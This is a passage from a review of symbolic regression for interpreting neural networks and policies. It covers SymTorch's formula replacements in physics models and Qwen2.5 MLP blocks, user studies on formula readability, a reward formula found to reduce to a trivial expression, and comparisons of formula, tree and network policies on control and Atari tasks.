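*SymTorch* automates the procedure for models written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The user marks a component, and the software records its data, passes them to PySR and can replace the component with the chosen formulas. Gradients still flow through the formulas, so the user can train the remaining weights to compensate for the formulas' errors.

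Unless the user chooses a complexity, the software picks the formula with the highest score

−log(lossⱼ / lossⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁),

which compares each formula on the Pareto front with the next simpler one. For one message in a network trained on a 1/r² force, the formulas of complexity 14, 16, 18 and 20 had losses of 0.0513, 0.0260, 0.0128 and 0.0125. The last three score 0.34, 0.35 and 0.01, so the software takes complexity 18. That formula is a constant plus a term proportional to m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³, where m₂ is the mass of the other particle.

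The true force also depends on m₁, the mass of the particle it acts on, but the formula omits it. *SymTorch* explains that the message function can either compute forces, which the node function then divides by m₁, or compute accelerations directly. Both give the same predictions. The missing m₁ indicates that this network computes accelerations, which its predictions could not show.

*SymTorch* also introduces a way to constrain the messages by gradually removing, during training, the components that vary least. With this pruning, the search found the right form for all eight messages it examined (two for each of four forces), though some formulas left out one direction or included a small extra constant. The search found the right form for six messages with the L1 penalty and for four with the unconstrained network.

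In another test, the network had to learn the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. The network received ten numbers, each a mixture of the three true variables. A linear layer compressed them to three, a small network predicted how these would change, and another linear layer converted the result back. On a later part of the path used for training, the network had a squared error of 8.2. Replacing the small network with formulas raised this to 15.7, and retraining the linear layers lowered it to 12.7. But over 200 paths from new starting points, the formulas had much lower errors than the original network, with or without the retraining. The paper suggests that the network had overfitted to its single training path. As with dark matter, the formulas did better partly because they did not copy the network exactly.

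Sometimes the network is only a means of producing data, so the formula has to describe the data but need not describe the network. *SymTorch* describes a network trained on ten measurements of heat spreading along a rod, with the heat equation as part of its training penalty. The trained network supplied 5,000 points for PySR, which returned sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t), while the exact solution is sin(πx)·e^(−1.974t). Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, likewise fit a network to data, split it into smaller networks and replace each with a formula. They report recovering all 120 equations in a standard physics benchmark when the data has no noise.

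### Replacing blocks of a language model

The most ambitious test in *SymTorch* uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains an MLP, a block that processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. The MLP takes 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. No symbolic search can handle that many variables.

The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which recorded data vary most. They kept 32 directions for a block's input and 8 for its output, then fitted eight formulas to 6,000 samples. In the modified model, the formulas compute the block's reduced output, and a linear step converts these eight numbers back to 1,536.

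They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is about the next one. The original model had a perplexity of 10.79 on Wikipedia text. For comparison, the researchers also removed the blocks entirely, and separately kept the original blocks but compressed their inputs and outputs in the same way:

| Blocks changed | Rise in perplexity with formulas | Rise with compression only | Rise with blocks removed | Gain in speed with formulas |
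|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% |

Replacing seven blocks also reduced memory use by 18.7%, but removing the same blocks saved just as much memory and was slightly faster. Unlike removal, the formulas preserve some of the quality that would otherwise be lost, about a fifth of it when a single block is replaced.

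*SymTorch* concludes that most of the loss comes from compression, because the formulas do about as well as the original blocks on compressed data. That is convincing for up to three blocks. With ten, the formulas had far lower perplexity than the compressed originals. Exact copies would have had the same perplexity, so the formulas can't have been close copies. They may have done better because short formulas react less strongly to inputs that earlier replacements have distorted.

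The researchers first tested every block separately, then replaced the least sensitive ones. This selection was essential because in the second layer, the formulas raised perplexity by almost 2,000, while compression alone raised it by 4.8.

The paper also claims that the versions with one to seven replaced blocks lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among similar open models. Its measurements support this only for one to four blocks. With five, the modified model had a perplexity of 14.21 and processed 5,302 tokens per second. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an unmodified model from Meta, had the same perplexity and processed 6,048. The versions with six and seven replaced blocks were slower than Llama and had higher perplexity. The comparison is rough because the models divide text into tokens differently. The speed test also ran without the caching that language models normally use when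 they generate text, so the gains in ordinary use may differ.

These formulas make the model faster but don't explain how it works. Their variables are 32 combinations of the model's 1,536 internal values, chosen for their high variance, and nobody has said what any of these combinations means. *SymTorch* evaluates the formulas by perplexity, speed and memory use but doesn't interpret them.

### A formula for a particle classifier

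A formula is easier to interpret if its variables already have names. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, studied ParticleNet-Lite, a graph network that classifies jets. A jet is a spray of particles from a collision, and the network estimates whether it began with a quark or a gluon. The network sees the individual particles. The formula instead uses quantities that physicists compute for the whole jet, such as the number of particles n, the variety of particle types S, and three measures of how energy is distributed, r, p and c:

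0.89·tanh³( 0.008c² / [p²(c − 0.29)²] − 0.008·S·r + 0.56/n ) + 0.061

Here, n is the number of particles divided by 100. The last term in the bracket makes physical sense because gluons radiate more than quarks, so a jet with many particles is more likely to come from a gluon. The first term is harder to explain. It grows without limit as c approaches 0.29, though tanh keeps the final score bounded.

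The main measure of accuracy was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen quark jet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen gluon jet. Vent and colleagues tested the models on jets from Pythia, the simulator that had produced the training data, and on jets from Herwig, which models part of the physics differently:

| Classifier | AUC on Pythia jets | AUC on Herwig jets |
|---|---|---|
| ParticleNet-Lite | 0.902 | 0.804 |
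| Small network on seven named quantities | 0.874 | 0.796 |
| Formula | 0.874 | 0.801 |

On Pythia jets, the formula orders 12.6% of pairs wrongly, compared with 9.8% for ParticleNet-Lite. On Herwig jets, the formula and both networks do much worse, with nearly equal error rates. This formula fails along with the networks, unlike the dark matter formula.

The AUC has a weakness as a measure of how well a formula copies a network, because it depends only on the order of the scores. When Vent and colleagues used the number of particles alone, the formula 17.7/n (with n as the plain count) had an AUC of 0.839, the same as much longer formulas that matched the network's probabilities far better.

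More importantly, the researchers fitted the formula to the small network, which they had trained on the seven named quantities, and not to ParticleNet-Lite. The formula therefore shows how well those quantities can separate quarks from gluons, but it is only indirect evidence about what ParticleNet-Lite does with individual particles.

### Matching outputs and describing the computation

Vent and colleagues ran the search five times at the same complexity. The five formulas had the same AUC of 0.874 and produced nearly the same distribution of scores. But they look nothing alike; one contains (c − 1.36)⁹ and another divides by r^(3/2). At most one could describe the steps the small network takes to reach its answer, and there is no reason to think any does.

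The arithmetic experiment in *SymTorch* has the same problem. The researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to multiply three-digit numbers and fitted formulas to its answers. The Pareto front included the correct formula, x₀x₁, but the selection rule preferred

x₁ · [x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀))].

*SymTorch* presents such formulas as approximations of the model's computation. But the search used only the questions and answers, and it's hard to see why a language model would take the sine of a whole number. According to this formula, the model multiplies x₁ by about 468.6 when x₀ is 465, and by almost exactly 466 when x₀ is 466. The sine probably lets the search fit a few isolated mistakes. Researchers can use the formula to choose which numbers to test again, but it doesn't explain the mistakes.

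If no short formula fits a network everywhere, a short formula can still fit it near a single input. SLIME, a 2025 method by Fong and Motani that *SymTorch* includes, finds such a formula by symbolic regression, while the older LIME uses a linear formula. SLIME usually matched the network more closely than LIME did, but its fit was sometimes poor. On a data set of Californian house prices, its R² was below zero at three of five test points, so even near those points the formula predicted the network's outputs worse than their average would have.

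Replacing a component is a stronger test than fitting a whole network's outputs, because the other layers have to use the formula's results. The replacement shows what the component contributes, as with the messages that turned out to be accelerations, but not how its layers compute it. The result is clearest when the network's design gives each component a separate job. *SymTorch* cites a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues with transformers, which have no separate component for the force between two bodies. The transformers predicted planetary orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's law.

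Finding out how a network computes something requires looking inside it, which Vent and colleagues did separately from their symbolic regression. ParticleNet-Lite computes 64 numbers for each jet, and they found that the direction of greatest variation in these numbers closely follows the number of particles. But a classifier that used only this direction had an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.839 for one that used the number of particles, so the direction also contains other information. The classifier that used this direction also did slightly better than the small network with all seven named quantities.

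A correlation of this kind also doesn't prove that the network uses the quantity. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) searched for circuits, small groups of components that carry out a particular operation, in a transformer that itself performs symbolic regression. It tested components by replacing their outputs with average values and checking what the model could still do. It found 28 circuits, 13 of which also worked on equations not used in the search. Two common shortcuts did not reliably identify the components that mattered. One was probing, which trains a small classifier to read a quantity from a network's internal numbers. Like a correlation, it shows only that the information is present. Showing that ParticleNet-Lite relies on the number of particles would require changing that direction inside the network and checking whether its classifications change as expected.

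## Can people understand the formulas?

Papers on symbolic regression often assume that people will understand a formula if it is short. *SatelliteFormula* (2025), a paper on formulas for satellite images, calls the number of nodes a key indicator of interpretability. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) is more cautious. It claims only that its formulas stand a chance of being interpretable, and does not try to interpret them. The word can mean at least four things:

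- The formula is short.
- A person can work out its output by hand.
- A person can tell what each term is for.
- A person can predict where it will fail, or prove that it has some property.

Two expressions from a study by Icke and Rosenberg (2012), *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, show how these come apart. The first is

e^√(log(t²)),

which has only five nodes. Most people would need a calculator to find that it gives about 4.4 at t = 3, and it is hard to see what the root is for. It is also undefined whenever t lies between −1 and 1, because the logarithm is then negative and has no real square root. The second expression is

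0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x,

which has 19 nodes but needs only multiplication and addition. Each coefficient shows how strongly its variable affects the result. If all five variables lie between 0 and 1, the result must lie between 0 and 1.5. The longer expression is easier to understand in every sense except the first.

### Remembering a formula and using it

Icke and Rosenberg showed 25 expressions to 20 people who had graduate degrees in scientific fields or were studying for them. The participants saw each expression on a screen for ten seconds, then wrote it down from memory and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). The short expression above had a median rating of 0.25, and 19 people reproduced it correctly. The long sum had a rating of 0.75, and only one person got it right.

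The ratings and errors had a correlation of 0.94 across all 25 expressions. Every expression with up to seven nodes had a rating of 0.3 or lower, and size alone accounted for 79% of the variation in ratings. Nesting also made expressions harder. These results seem to support node count as a measure of difficulty, but the task mainly tested memory. A reader can reproduce e^√(log(t²)) without noticing that it is undefined for small t. Twelve people reproduced log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x), but nobody asked them whether they had noticed that x cancels out.

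Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked people to use the formulas. They recruited 334 respondents through research groups, Twitter and a mathematics forum on Reddit. Each answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Four questions were about outputs, such as the value of

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

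for x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost −1, so the answer is −41. The other four were about behaviour over an interval. One of these concerned the formula 5·√(sin(x − 3.14)) for x between −1 and 1. It is bounded but not always defined, because the sine is negative for most positive x.

For each type of formula, the researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence. They then fitted an equation to the resulting scores:

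score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the size of the formula, n is the number of operations, f is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as roots and sines, and c is the number of times one of these acts directly on another. Adding one more variable with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points. Applying a cosine lowers it by 4.1 points, or 8.6 if the cosine acts directly on a sine. By this estimate, one nested cosine makes a formula harder to understand by about as much as nine or ten extra variables. The weights that Hein and colleagues chose by judgement also give tanh a larger penalty than a plus, but they do not account for nesting.

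The equation is only a rough guide. It explains about half the variation in the scores, and the researchers fitted it to just 73 data points after merging formulas with the same four counts. The questions tested whether people can compute outputs and recognise simple properties. They could not test whether people know what a term is for, because the variables in a random formula don't stand for anything.

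Virgolin and colleagues also used the score instead of length to guide a symbolic regression search. The resulting formulas were often slightly longer but contained fewer nested functions. The researchers judged them at least as easy to interpret but did not run a second survey to confirm this. A single score also doesn't account for differences between readers. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), the group therefore used one user's feedback to teach the search which formulas that user finds readable.

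### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), 930 people worked out the outputs of three kinds of model, first for a given input and then for a changed one:

| Model | Correct for the given input | Correct for the changed input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

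Logistic regression is a short formula, a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped function. People did much better with the decision tree, which only required following a few yes-or-no questions. On the first task, the formula's small lead over the network could be due to chance. The networks must have been tiny for people to compute them by hand, so the study suggests that much of a formula's advantage over a network comes from its smaller size. It isn't evidence that people can follow a network of normal size.

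People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear formula that used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some saw its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. All versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

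In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. The experiment also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

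This is probably because the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments. The participants were members of the public making a series of estimates, and an engineer with a week to study a controller might do better. Still, seeing the formula did not help the participants correct for its flaw, even though the flaw was visible.

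Recent studies test policies in a similar way. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning had to infer the actions of a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. *ReShap* (2026) combines a similar task with a questionnaire on how much people trust an agent after watching it play. Trust is a weaker measure of understanding. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-feature formula than in the eight-feature black box, but their own estimates were no closer to the formula's predictions than to the black box's.

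### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, proposed two measures of interpretability that need no human subjects. They copied trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including decision trees, linear rules and small networks, and rewrote each one as a sequence of arithmetic and comparisons. For instance, a linear policy for the mountain car task became three weighted sums and a search for the largest.

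The time the program takes to choose one action is a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These measures can rank policies differently, because a large tree uses only one branch for each decision but takes a long time to read. Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by running time, as earlier user studies had found, but some networks were more interpretable than trees when measured by size.

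Kohler and colleagues did not test policies found by symbolic regression, and running time could be a misleading guide to how well people understand these. A computer can easily evaluate a cosine inside a sine, but the survey by Virgolin and colleagues suggests that people have trouble with it. Neither measure would change if someone replaced the pole's angle with a variable of unknown meaning.

Researchers can also use language models in place of human readers to test how understandable a program is. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) had GPT-4 explain a program in everyday language. A second copy of the model then tried to rebuild the program from the explanation, and the score measured how similarly the two programs behaved. Scores fell when they added useless code or used deliberately obscure programs.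 They warn that a language model may know more or less than the intended readers, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard.

This test would be too easy for short formulas. The explanation may include numbers, so it can just be the formula in words, for example "multiply the angle by 17.17 and add 1.2 times its speed". *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a related problem with tests in which a language model predicts another model's outputs from an explanation. The language model can predict correctly without using the explanation, so a correct prediction doesn't necessarily show that the explanation was useful.

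### A reward written as a formula

The learned rewards of Sheikh and colleagues show how hard it can be to judge a formula by its appearance. Their method, called LISR, is for tasks in which the agent learns its score only at the end of an episode. It creates a reward for every step, using a population of learners that each have a formula and a neural policy. One generation works as follows:

1. The policies act, and their experience goes into a shared store.
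2. Each learner draws samples from the store, uses its own formula to compute a reward for every step, and trains its neural policy on these rewards.
3. Each policy receives a score, the sum of the task's own rewards over an episode.
4. The formulas behind the best policies survive, and crossover and mutation replace the others.

A second population of neural policies evolves through direct changes to the weights and adds its experience to the same store. The final choice is the highest-scoring policy from either population.

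LISR clearly outperformed evolution alone on three of four simulated robots. The learners with formulas did poorly on the robots without the evolved policies. On four tasks with discrete actions, mostly video games, LISR did best on three and tied with a neural method called Curiosity on the fourth. On two of these tasks, PixelCopter and Catcher, the learners with formulas reached the maximum score by themselves. In simulated football, LISR did about as well as IMPALA, an established neural method, when the goal was empty, but did worse against a goalkeeper.

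Sheikh and colleagues credit the formulas for the improvement over evolution alone. Some of the improvement may instead come from gradient training, which evolution alone lacks. The winning policy may also be one of the evolved policies, which were never trained on a formula.

In PixelCopter, the player steers a helicopter past blocks. Sheikh and colleagues print one reward formula for this game and count 22 operations in it, while Curiosity computes its reward using three networks with a total of 5,634 parameters. They say the formula appears to rely on trigonometric functions of the positions in the game, and that they can't claim it is interpretable, only that it is easier to parse than a network.

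In the printed code, however, the positions make no difference. The last lines compute

reward = min(a/10, z),

where a is the number that stands for the agent's action, and z is 1 if two quantities P and Q are equal and 0 otherwise. P is minus an absolute value, so it is never positive. Q is either a² or a tenth of a maximum that is at least 1, so it is never negative. The two can be equal only if both are zero, which requires a = 0, and the reward is then min(0, 1) = 0. In every other case z is 0. The whole formula therefore reduces to

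reward = min(a/10, 0),

which contains none of the seven variables that describe the game. If the two actions have the numbers 0 and 1, as is common, the reward is zero at every step, and a policy can't learn from it how to fly.

This is puzzling, because PixelCopter is one of the games that learners with formulas solved by themselves. The printed code may contain a mistake, or selection by score may have found a good policy that depended little on this reward. The formula fits in a dozen printed lines, yet the researchers who found it described it wrongly. But anyone can find the error with pencil and paper, which would be nearly impossible with a network of 5,634 parameters.

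Even a fully understood reward shows only what training encouraged. The policy trained on it is still a neural network, as is a classifier with a readable activation function. Later work has made other parts of the reward readable. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) learned decision trees from preferences generated by known reward functions, so the researchers could compare each tree with the true reward. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, divide a task into stages and use formulas to decide when the agent has moved to the next stage.

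### What a formula allows when nobody understands it

People can also analyse a formula they find hard to read. They can differentiate it, put bounds on its output, compare it with formulas from other runs, or check it with a solver, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample. The evidence is much better for some of these uses than for others.

Guo and colleagues used derivatives to study the stability of their CartPole rule, and the proofs with Lyapunov functions also depend on derivatives. Software can differentiate neural networks too, but the derivative of a short formula may be simple enough to use in a proof.

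The limits of a formula's output are often easy to find. For traffic that can't tolerate delay, DeRAN used the formula 1.74s + 1.26s² + 0.62sL − 0.74q. If all three variables lie between 0 and 1, the result must lie between −0.74 and 3.62, whatever happens on the network. The same kind of reasoning exposed the PixelCopter reward.

Comparing runs has also worked in practice. Hein and colleagues searched for a pole controller ten times, and the resulting formulas agreed closely, which is a reason to trust them. Comparison is harder when formulas look different but behave alike, as Vent and colleagues' five jet classifiers do. *Quantifying Behavioral Dissimilarity Between Mathematical Expressions* (2024) proposes a measure based on how expressions behave, though mainly to improve the search for formulas.

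The evidence on solvers comes from neural networks. Kohler and colleagues give the example of asking whether a lunar lander close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. If a solver proves that this can't happen, the policy is safe in that respect throughout the region. They timed proofs for 500 random questions of this kind per task. Proofs took much longer for the larger networks, though all the networks tested were small and used ReLU units. A solver may never reach an answer for formulas with sines or exponentials.

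Sheikh and colleagues suggest that symbolic rewards are suitable for formal verification and that engineers could trace an unstable policy to particular operations in its reward, but they did not try either.

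## What performance is lost or gained by using a formula?

A formula with 13 nodes beat a neural network at balancing a pole, but on the one-legged hopper robot the best formula from ESPL scored 11% below the best network. Researchers disagree about which outcome to expect in general.

### The case for a trade-off and the case against it

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", a conflict he called the Occam dilemma. A common reason for this view is that simple models have fewer degrees of freedom. A large enough network can closely imitate any smooth formula over a limited range of inputs, and can also represent functions that no short formula can. With unlimited data and perfect training, the best network should therefore do about as well as the best short formula, and possibly much better.

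The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Finite data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, called the "Rashomon set". If this set is large and varied, it probably contains models that a simpler model can closely approximate, so the simpler model is accurate too.

Suppose the most accurate model of some data is x + 0.05·sin(20x), but the data are so noisy that models differing by less than 0.1 can't be told apart. The straight line x is never more than 0.05 away from that model, so it is just as good in practice. With almost no noise, the line would be measurably less accurate. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which one can prove that simpler accurate models exist before anyone has found them.

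There is good evidence that simple models can be as accurate as black-box models on tables of noisy data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single decision tree matched the black-box models on a set of credit records, with an accuracy of 72.3%. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb for other data. If several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, all perform about equally well, a simple model of similar accuracy may exist.

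The two positions are closer than they seem. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, notes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for problems without noise, such as image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair and large networks dominate. She also suspects that Breiman's "simple" models were mostly linear models and unoptimised trees, whereas hers include carefully optimised trees and sums of one curve per variable. There may also be accurate simple models that no search can find.

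### What this means for control

If Breiman is right, more complex policies should earn higher returns, and their advantage should grow as tasks get harder. Rudin's argument is about prediction from noisy data, and many simulated control tasks have no noise. Her argument applies to control only if many different policies earn nearly the same return. That is plausible for balancing the pole, where different pushes can work equally well, but less plausible for a robot that must time the movements of many joints.

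For one kind of task there is a proof. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider mazes with k obstacles in d dimensions. They show that a decision tree with a linear formula at each branching point can represent an optimal policy, and that its depth grows at most in proportion to

log k + 2^d.

With 1,000 obstacles in two dimensions, this is about 10 + 4 = 14. Doubling the number of obstacles adds only 1, but in ten dimensions the second term alone is 1,024. Kohler and colleagues object that the proof assumes trees are interpretable. A tree of depth 14 can have 16,384 end points, although a single decision follows only one path through it.

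A formula's restricted form should help in some situations. With little data, fewer short formulas than networks will fit by accident. A formula can also be right outside the training range if the dynamics are smooth, involve few variables and follow a law that the operators can express, as with EQL's cart and pole. Formulas may also do better when the simulator is imperfect, as on the pole task.

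Formulas are likely to do badly when the input is an image, because no single pixel means much. Searching for a formula is harder when a task has many inputs or many coordinated actions. It is also harder when the task requires long memory, although the formulas for the industrial benchmark worked using only a few of the past measurements.

### How the number of candidates grows

A small count shows why extra inputs are so costly. Take expressions built only from plus, minus and times. With k operators there are k + 1 leaves, and the number of possible trees is

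C_k · 3^k · L^(k+1),

where L is the number of different symbols a leaf can hold and C_k is the number of ways to arrange the operators (1, 2, 5, 14 and so on). The pole has four state variables, which with a constant makes L = 5. One operator gives 3 × 5² = 75 expressions. Two operators can be arranged in two ways, as in (a + b) × c and a + (b × c), which gives 2 × 3² × 5³ = 2,250.

| Nodes | 4 variables (pole) | 24 variables (two-legged walker) | 180 variables (Seaquest, a video game) |
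|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,250 | 281,250 | 107 million |
| 9 | 3.5 million | 11 billion | 220 trillion |
| 13 | 7.5 billion | 590 trillion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

The count includes many equivalent expressions, such as x + y and y + x, but it treats all constants as one symbol and leaves out functions such as sine. A search that tests a million formulas could cover every pole expression with seven nodes, but only about one in 7,500 of those with 13 nodes.

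Search programs therefore have to skip most possible expressions. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, limits the length of expressions and adds constraints against redundant ones. Gradient methods such as ESPL do not list the candidates, but they can get stuck on a poor formula.

### A four-legged robot

In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) compared formulas with two other replacements for a neural policy on a simulated four-legged robot. One was a boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The other was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up learned curves for single variables and tables for pairs of variables. The policy sets targets for 12 joints (a hip, thigh and calf joint on each leg) 50 times a second.

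All three copied a neural expert, using a modified form of DAgger. In DAgger, the copy controls the robot and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the copy reaches, so the data include states the expert would not have visited. To keep the robot upright early on, Acero and Li let the expert choose every action at first, then every second one, and finally every eighth.

| Policy | R² against the expert, over four gaits | Walking without the expert |
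|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.96–0.99 | Stable |
| Boosted trees | 0.95–0.99 | Stable |
| Formulas | 0.66–0.73 | Failed after a couple of gait cycles |

The boosted trees outscored the expert, by more than 10% at walking. The formulas performed well when the expert chose every second action, but not when they chose every action themselves. On this task, formulas clearly performed worse than other supposedly readable models.

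This result does not rule out a good formula. The search ran for only 20 iterations per round, and Acero and Li say that longer runs might have helped but took too much time. The formulas also had to imitate the expert, which has worked badly on other tasks. They were not short either, since each could have a complexity of up to 90, or up to 1,080 in total for 12 joints.

### Trees suit grids, formulas suit physics

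*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly on the task by gradient descent. The paper compares it with a neural policy and with trees copied from that policy. These are average returns over five training runs with five test episodes each:

| Task | Network | Tree trained directly | Copied tree (depth 8) |
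|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | −150 |

The trees nearly matched the network on three tasks and did much worse on the other two. Each branch compares one variable with a threshold, so a tree can only approximate the slanted boundary of a rule like "push right if θ + θ' is positive", using a staircase of many branches. A formula can represent the same sum exactly with three nodes.

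ESPL's formulas scored −152 on Pendulum and 284 on Lunar Lander, far better than the trees. The comparison is loose because those scores come from the best of three runs and the Lunar Lander formulas set continuous engine power. But the gap is wide, and the formula for the main engine multiplies a speed term by a height term, which is hard for a tree to represent.

In a grid world, the advantage shifts to the tree. SYMPOL's tree scored 0.95 on a task where an agent must find a gap in a strip of lava, compared with 0.76 for the network. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, likewise finds that trees do best on tabular data, where single thresholds are often meaningful, and struggle more with areas such as reinforcement learning and images.

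The largest comparison across kinds of policy does not include policies found by formula search. Kohler and colleagues trained linear rules, trees, trees with slanted splits and small networks to imitate neural experts on 16 tasks. No kind of policy was best on every task. A small network offered the best compromise between return and readability on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on the video game Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 variables even after software converts the image into a list of objects.

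One of the study's two measures of interpretability was how long a policy took to run. Among the good policies, the number of state variables was also by far the best predictor of this time. Part of that relationship is built in, because a linear rule has one term for each variable-action pair.

### Formulas that play from images

A formula can't do much with raw pixels, but a network can first turn the image into named quantities. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, built such a system, called INSIGHT, for nine Atari games:

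1. Trained neural agents play each game to produce about 10,000 frames. Existing vision models find and track the objects in them.
2. A smaller perception network learns to predict the position and size of each object, and whether it is on the screen.
3. A neural policy plays the game and learns from the score. It uses the perception network's internal values, which contain more than the positions.
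4. An EQL network learns to choose the same actions from the positions alone. Its building blocks are constants, addition, multiplication, squares and cubes, and a penalty keeps it sparse.

Steps 3 and 4 happen together while the perception network keeps learning, so the score can improve the positions. Freezing the perception network after step 2 hurt performance.

The table compares INSIGHT with a network of the same design that learns from images, a network that sees only the predicted positions, and formulas that deep symbolic policy (DSP) found from such positions. All scores except the human ones are averages over three runs.

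| Game | INSIGHT | Network on images | Network on positions | DSP | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 | −1 | 9.3 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 | 355 | 5,775 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 934 | 41 | 310 |
| Qbert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 | 558 | 13,455 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 718 | 223 | 1,652 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 | 193 | 20,182 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 | 4 | 32 |
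| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 32.4 | 21.5 | 29.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 | 2,937 | 15,693 |

INSIGHT did better than the image network on seven games and slightly worse on two. Some of these differences mean little because scores varied so much between runs. The image network's standard deviation on Breakout was 184, and on Enduro the standard deviation was larger than the average. INSIGHT also had more information, because the image network was not trained on object positions.

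The formulas also beat the network trained on positions in eight games, although that network could have imitated them. This is probably because the formulas copied a policy that had access to more information, while the network had to explore the game with its limited view. Short expressions are enough to play these games at this level, but finding them took a neural policy. DSP's failure on most of the games supports the second point.

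The variables in the formulas only approximate the quantities they are named after. In Pong, the positions that the formula used were off by an average of 1.3% of the screen, but in Freeway the error was 14.8%, so a term labelled as a car's position may refer to a place some way from the car.

Reading the Pong policy showed that, at one moment in the game, the action depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball, which suggests that the agent had learned to exploit a predictable opponent. Luo and colleagues got this explanation from GPT-4, which also made some mistakes about the formula and the motion.

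INSIGHT also did better than the networks in a driving simulator. After 5 million steps it succeeded in 63% of attempts, compared with 49% for the image network.

### Later work on Atari

*ReShap*, a later study, tests other kinds of readable policy. A network compresses each image into 16 numbers, and a simpler model learns to copy the agent's actions from them. Decision trees kept almost all of the agent's return on Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action, achieved 74% to 107% of it. Linear regression's return fell to nearly zero on RoadRunner.

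That last failure comes mostly from treating action numbers as quantities, rather than from using a linear formula. *ReShap* fits one weighted sum to the number of the action and rounds the result, so a state halfway between action 2 and action 6 gets action 4, which may be an unrelated move. The trees are hard to interpret because the 16 numbers have no names. A branch that tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81 preserves the return, but a reader learns almost nothing from it.

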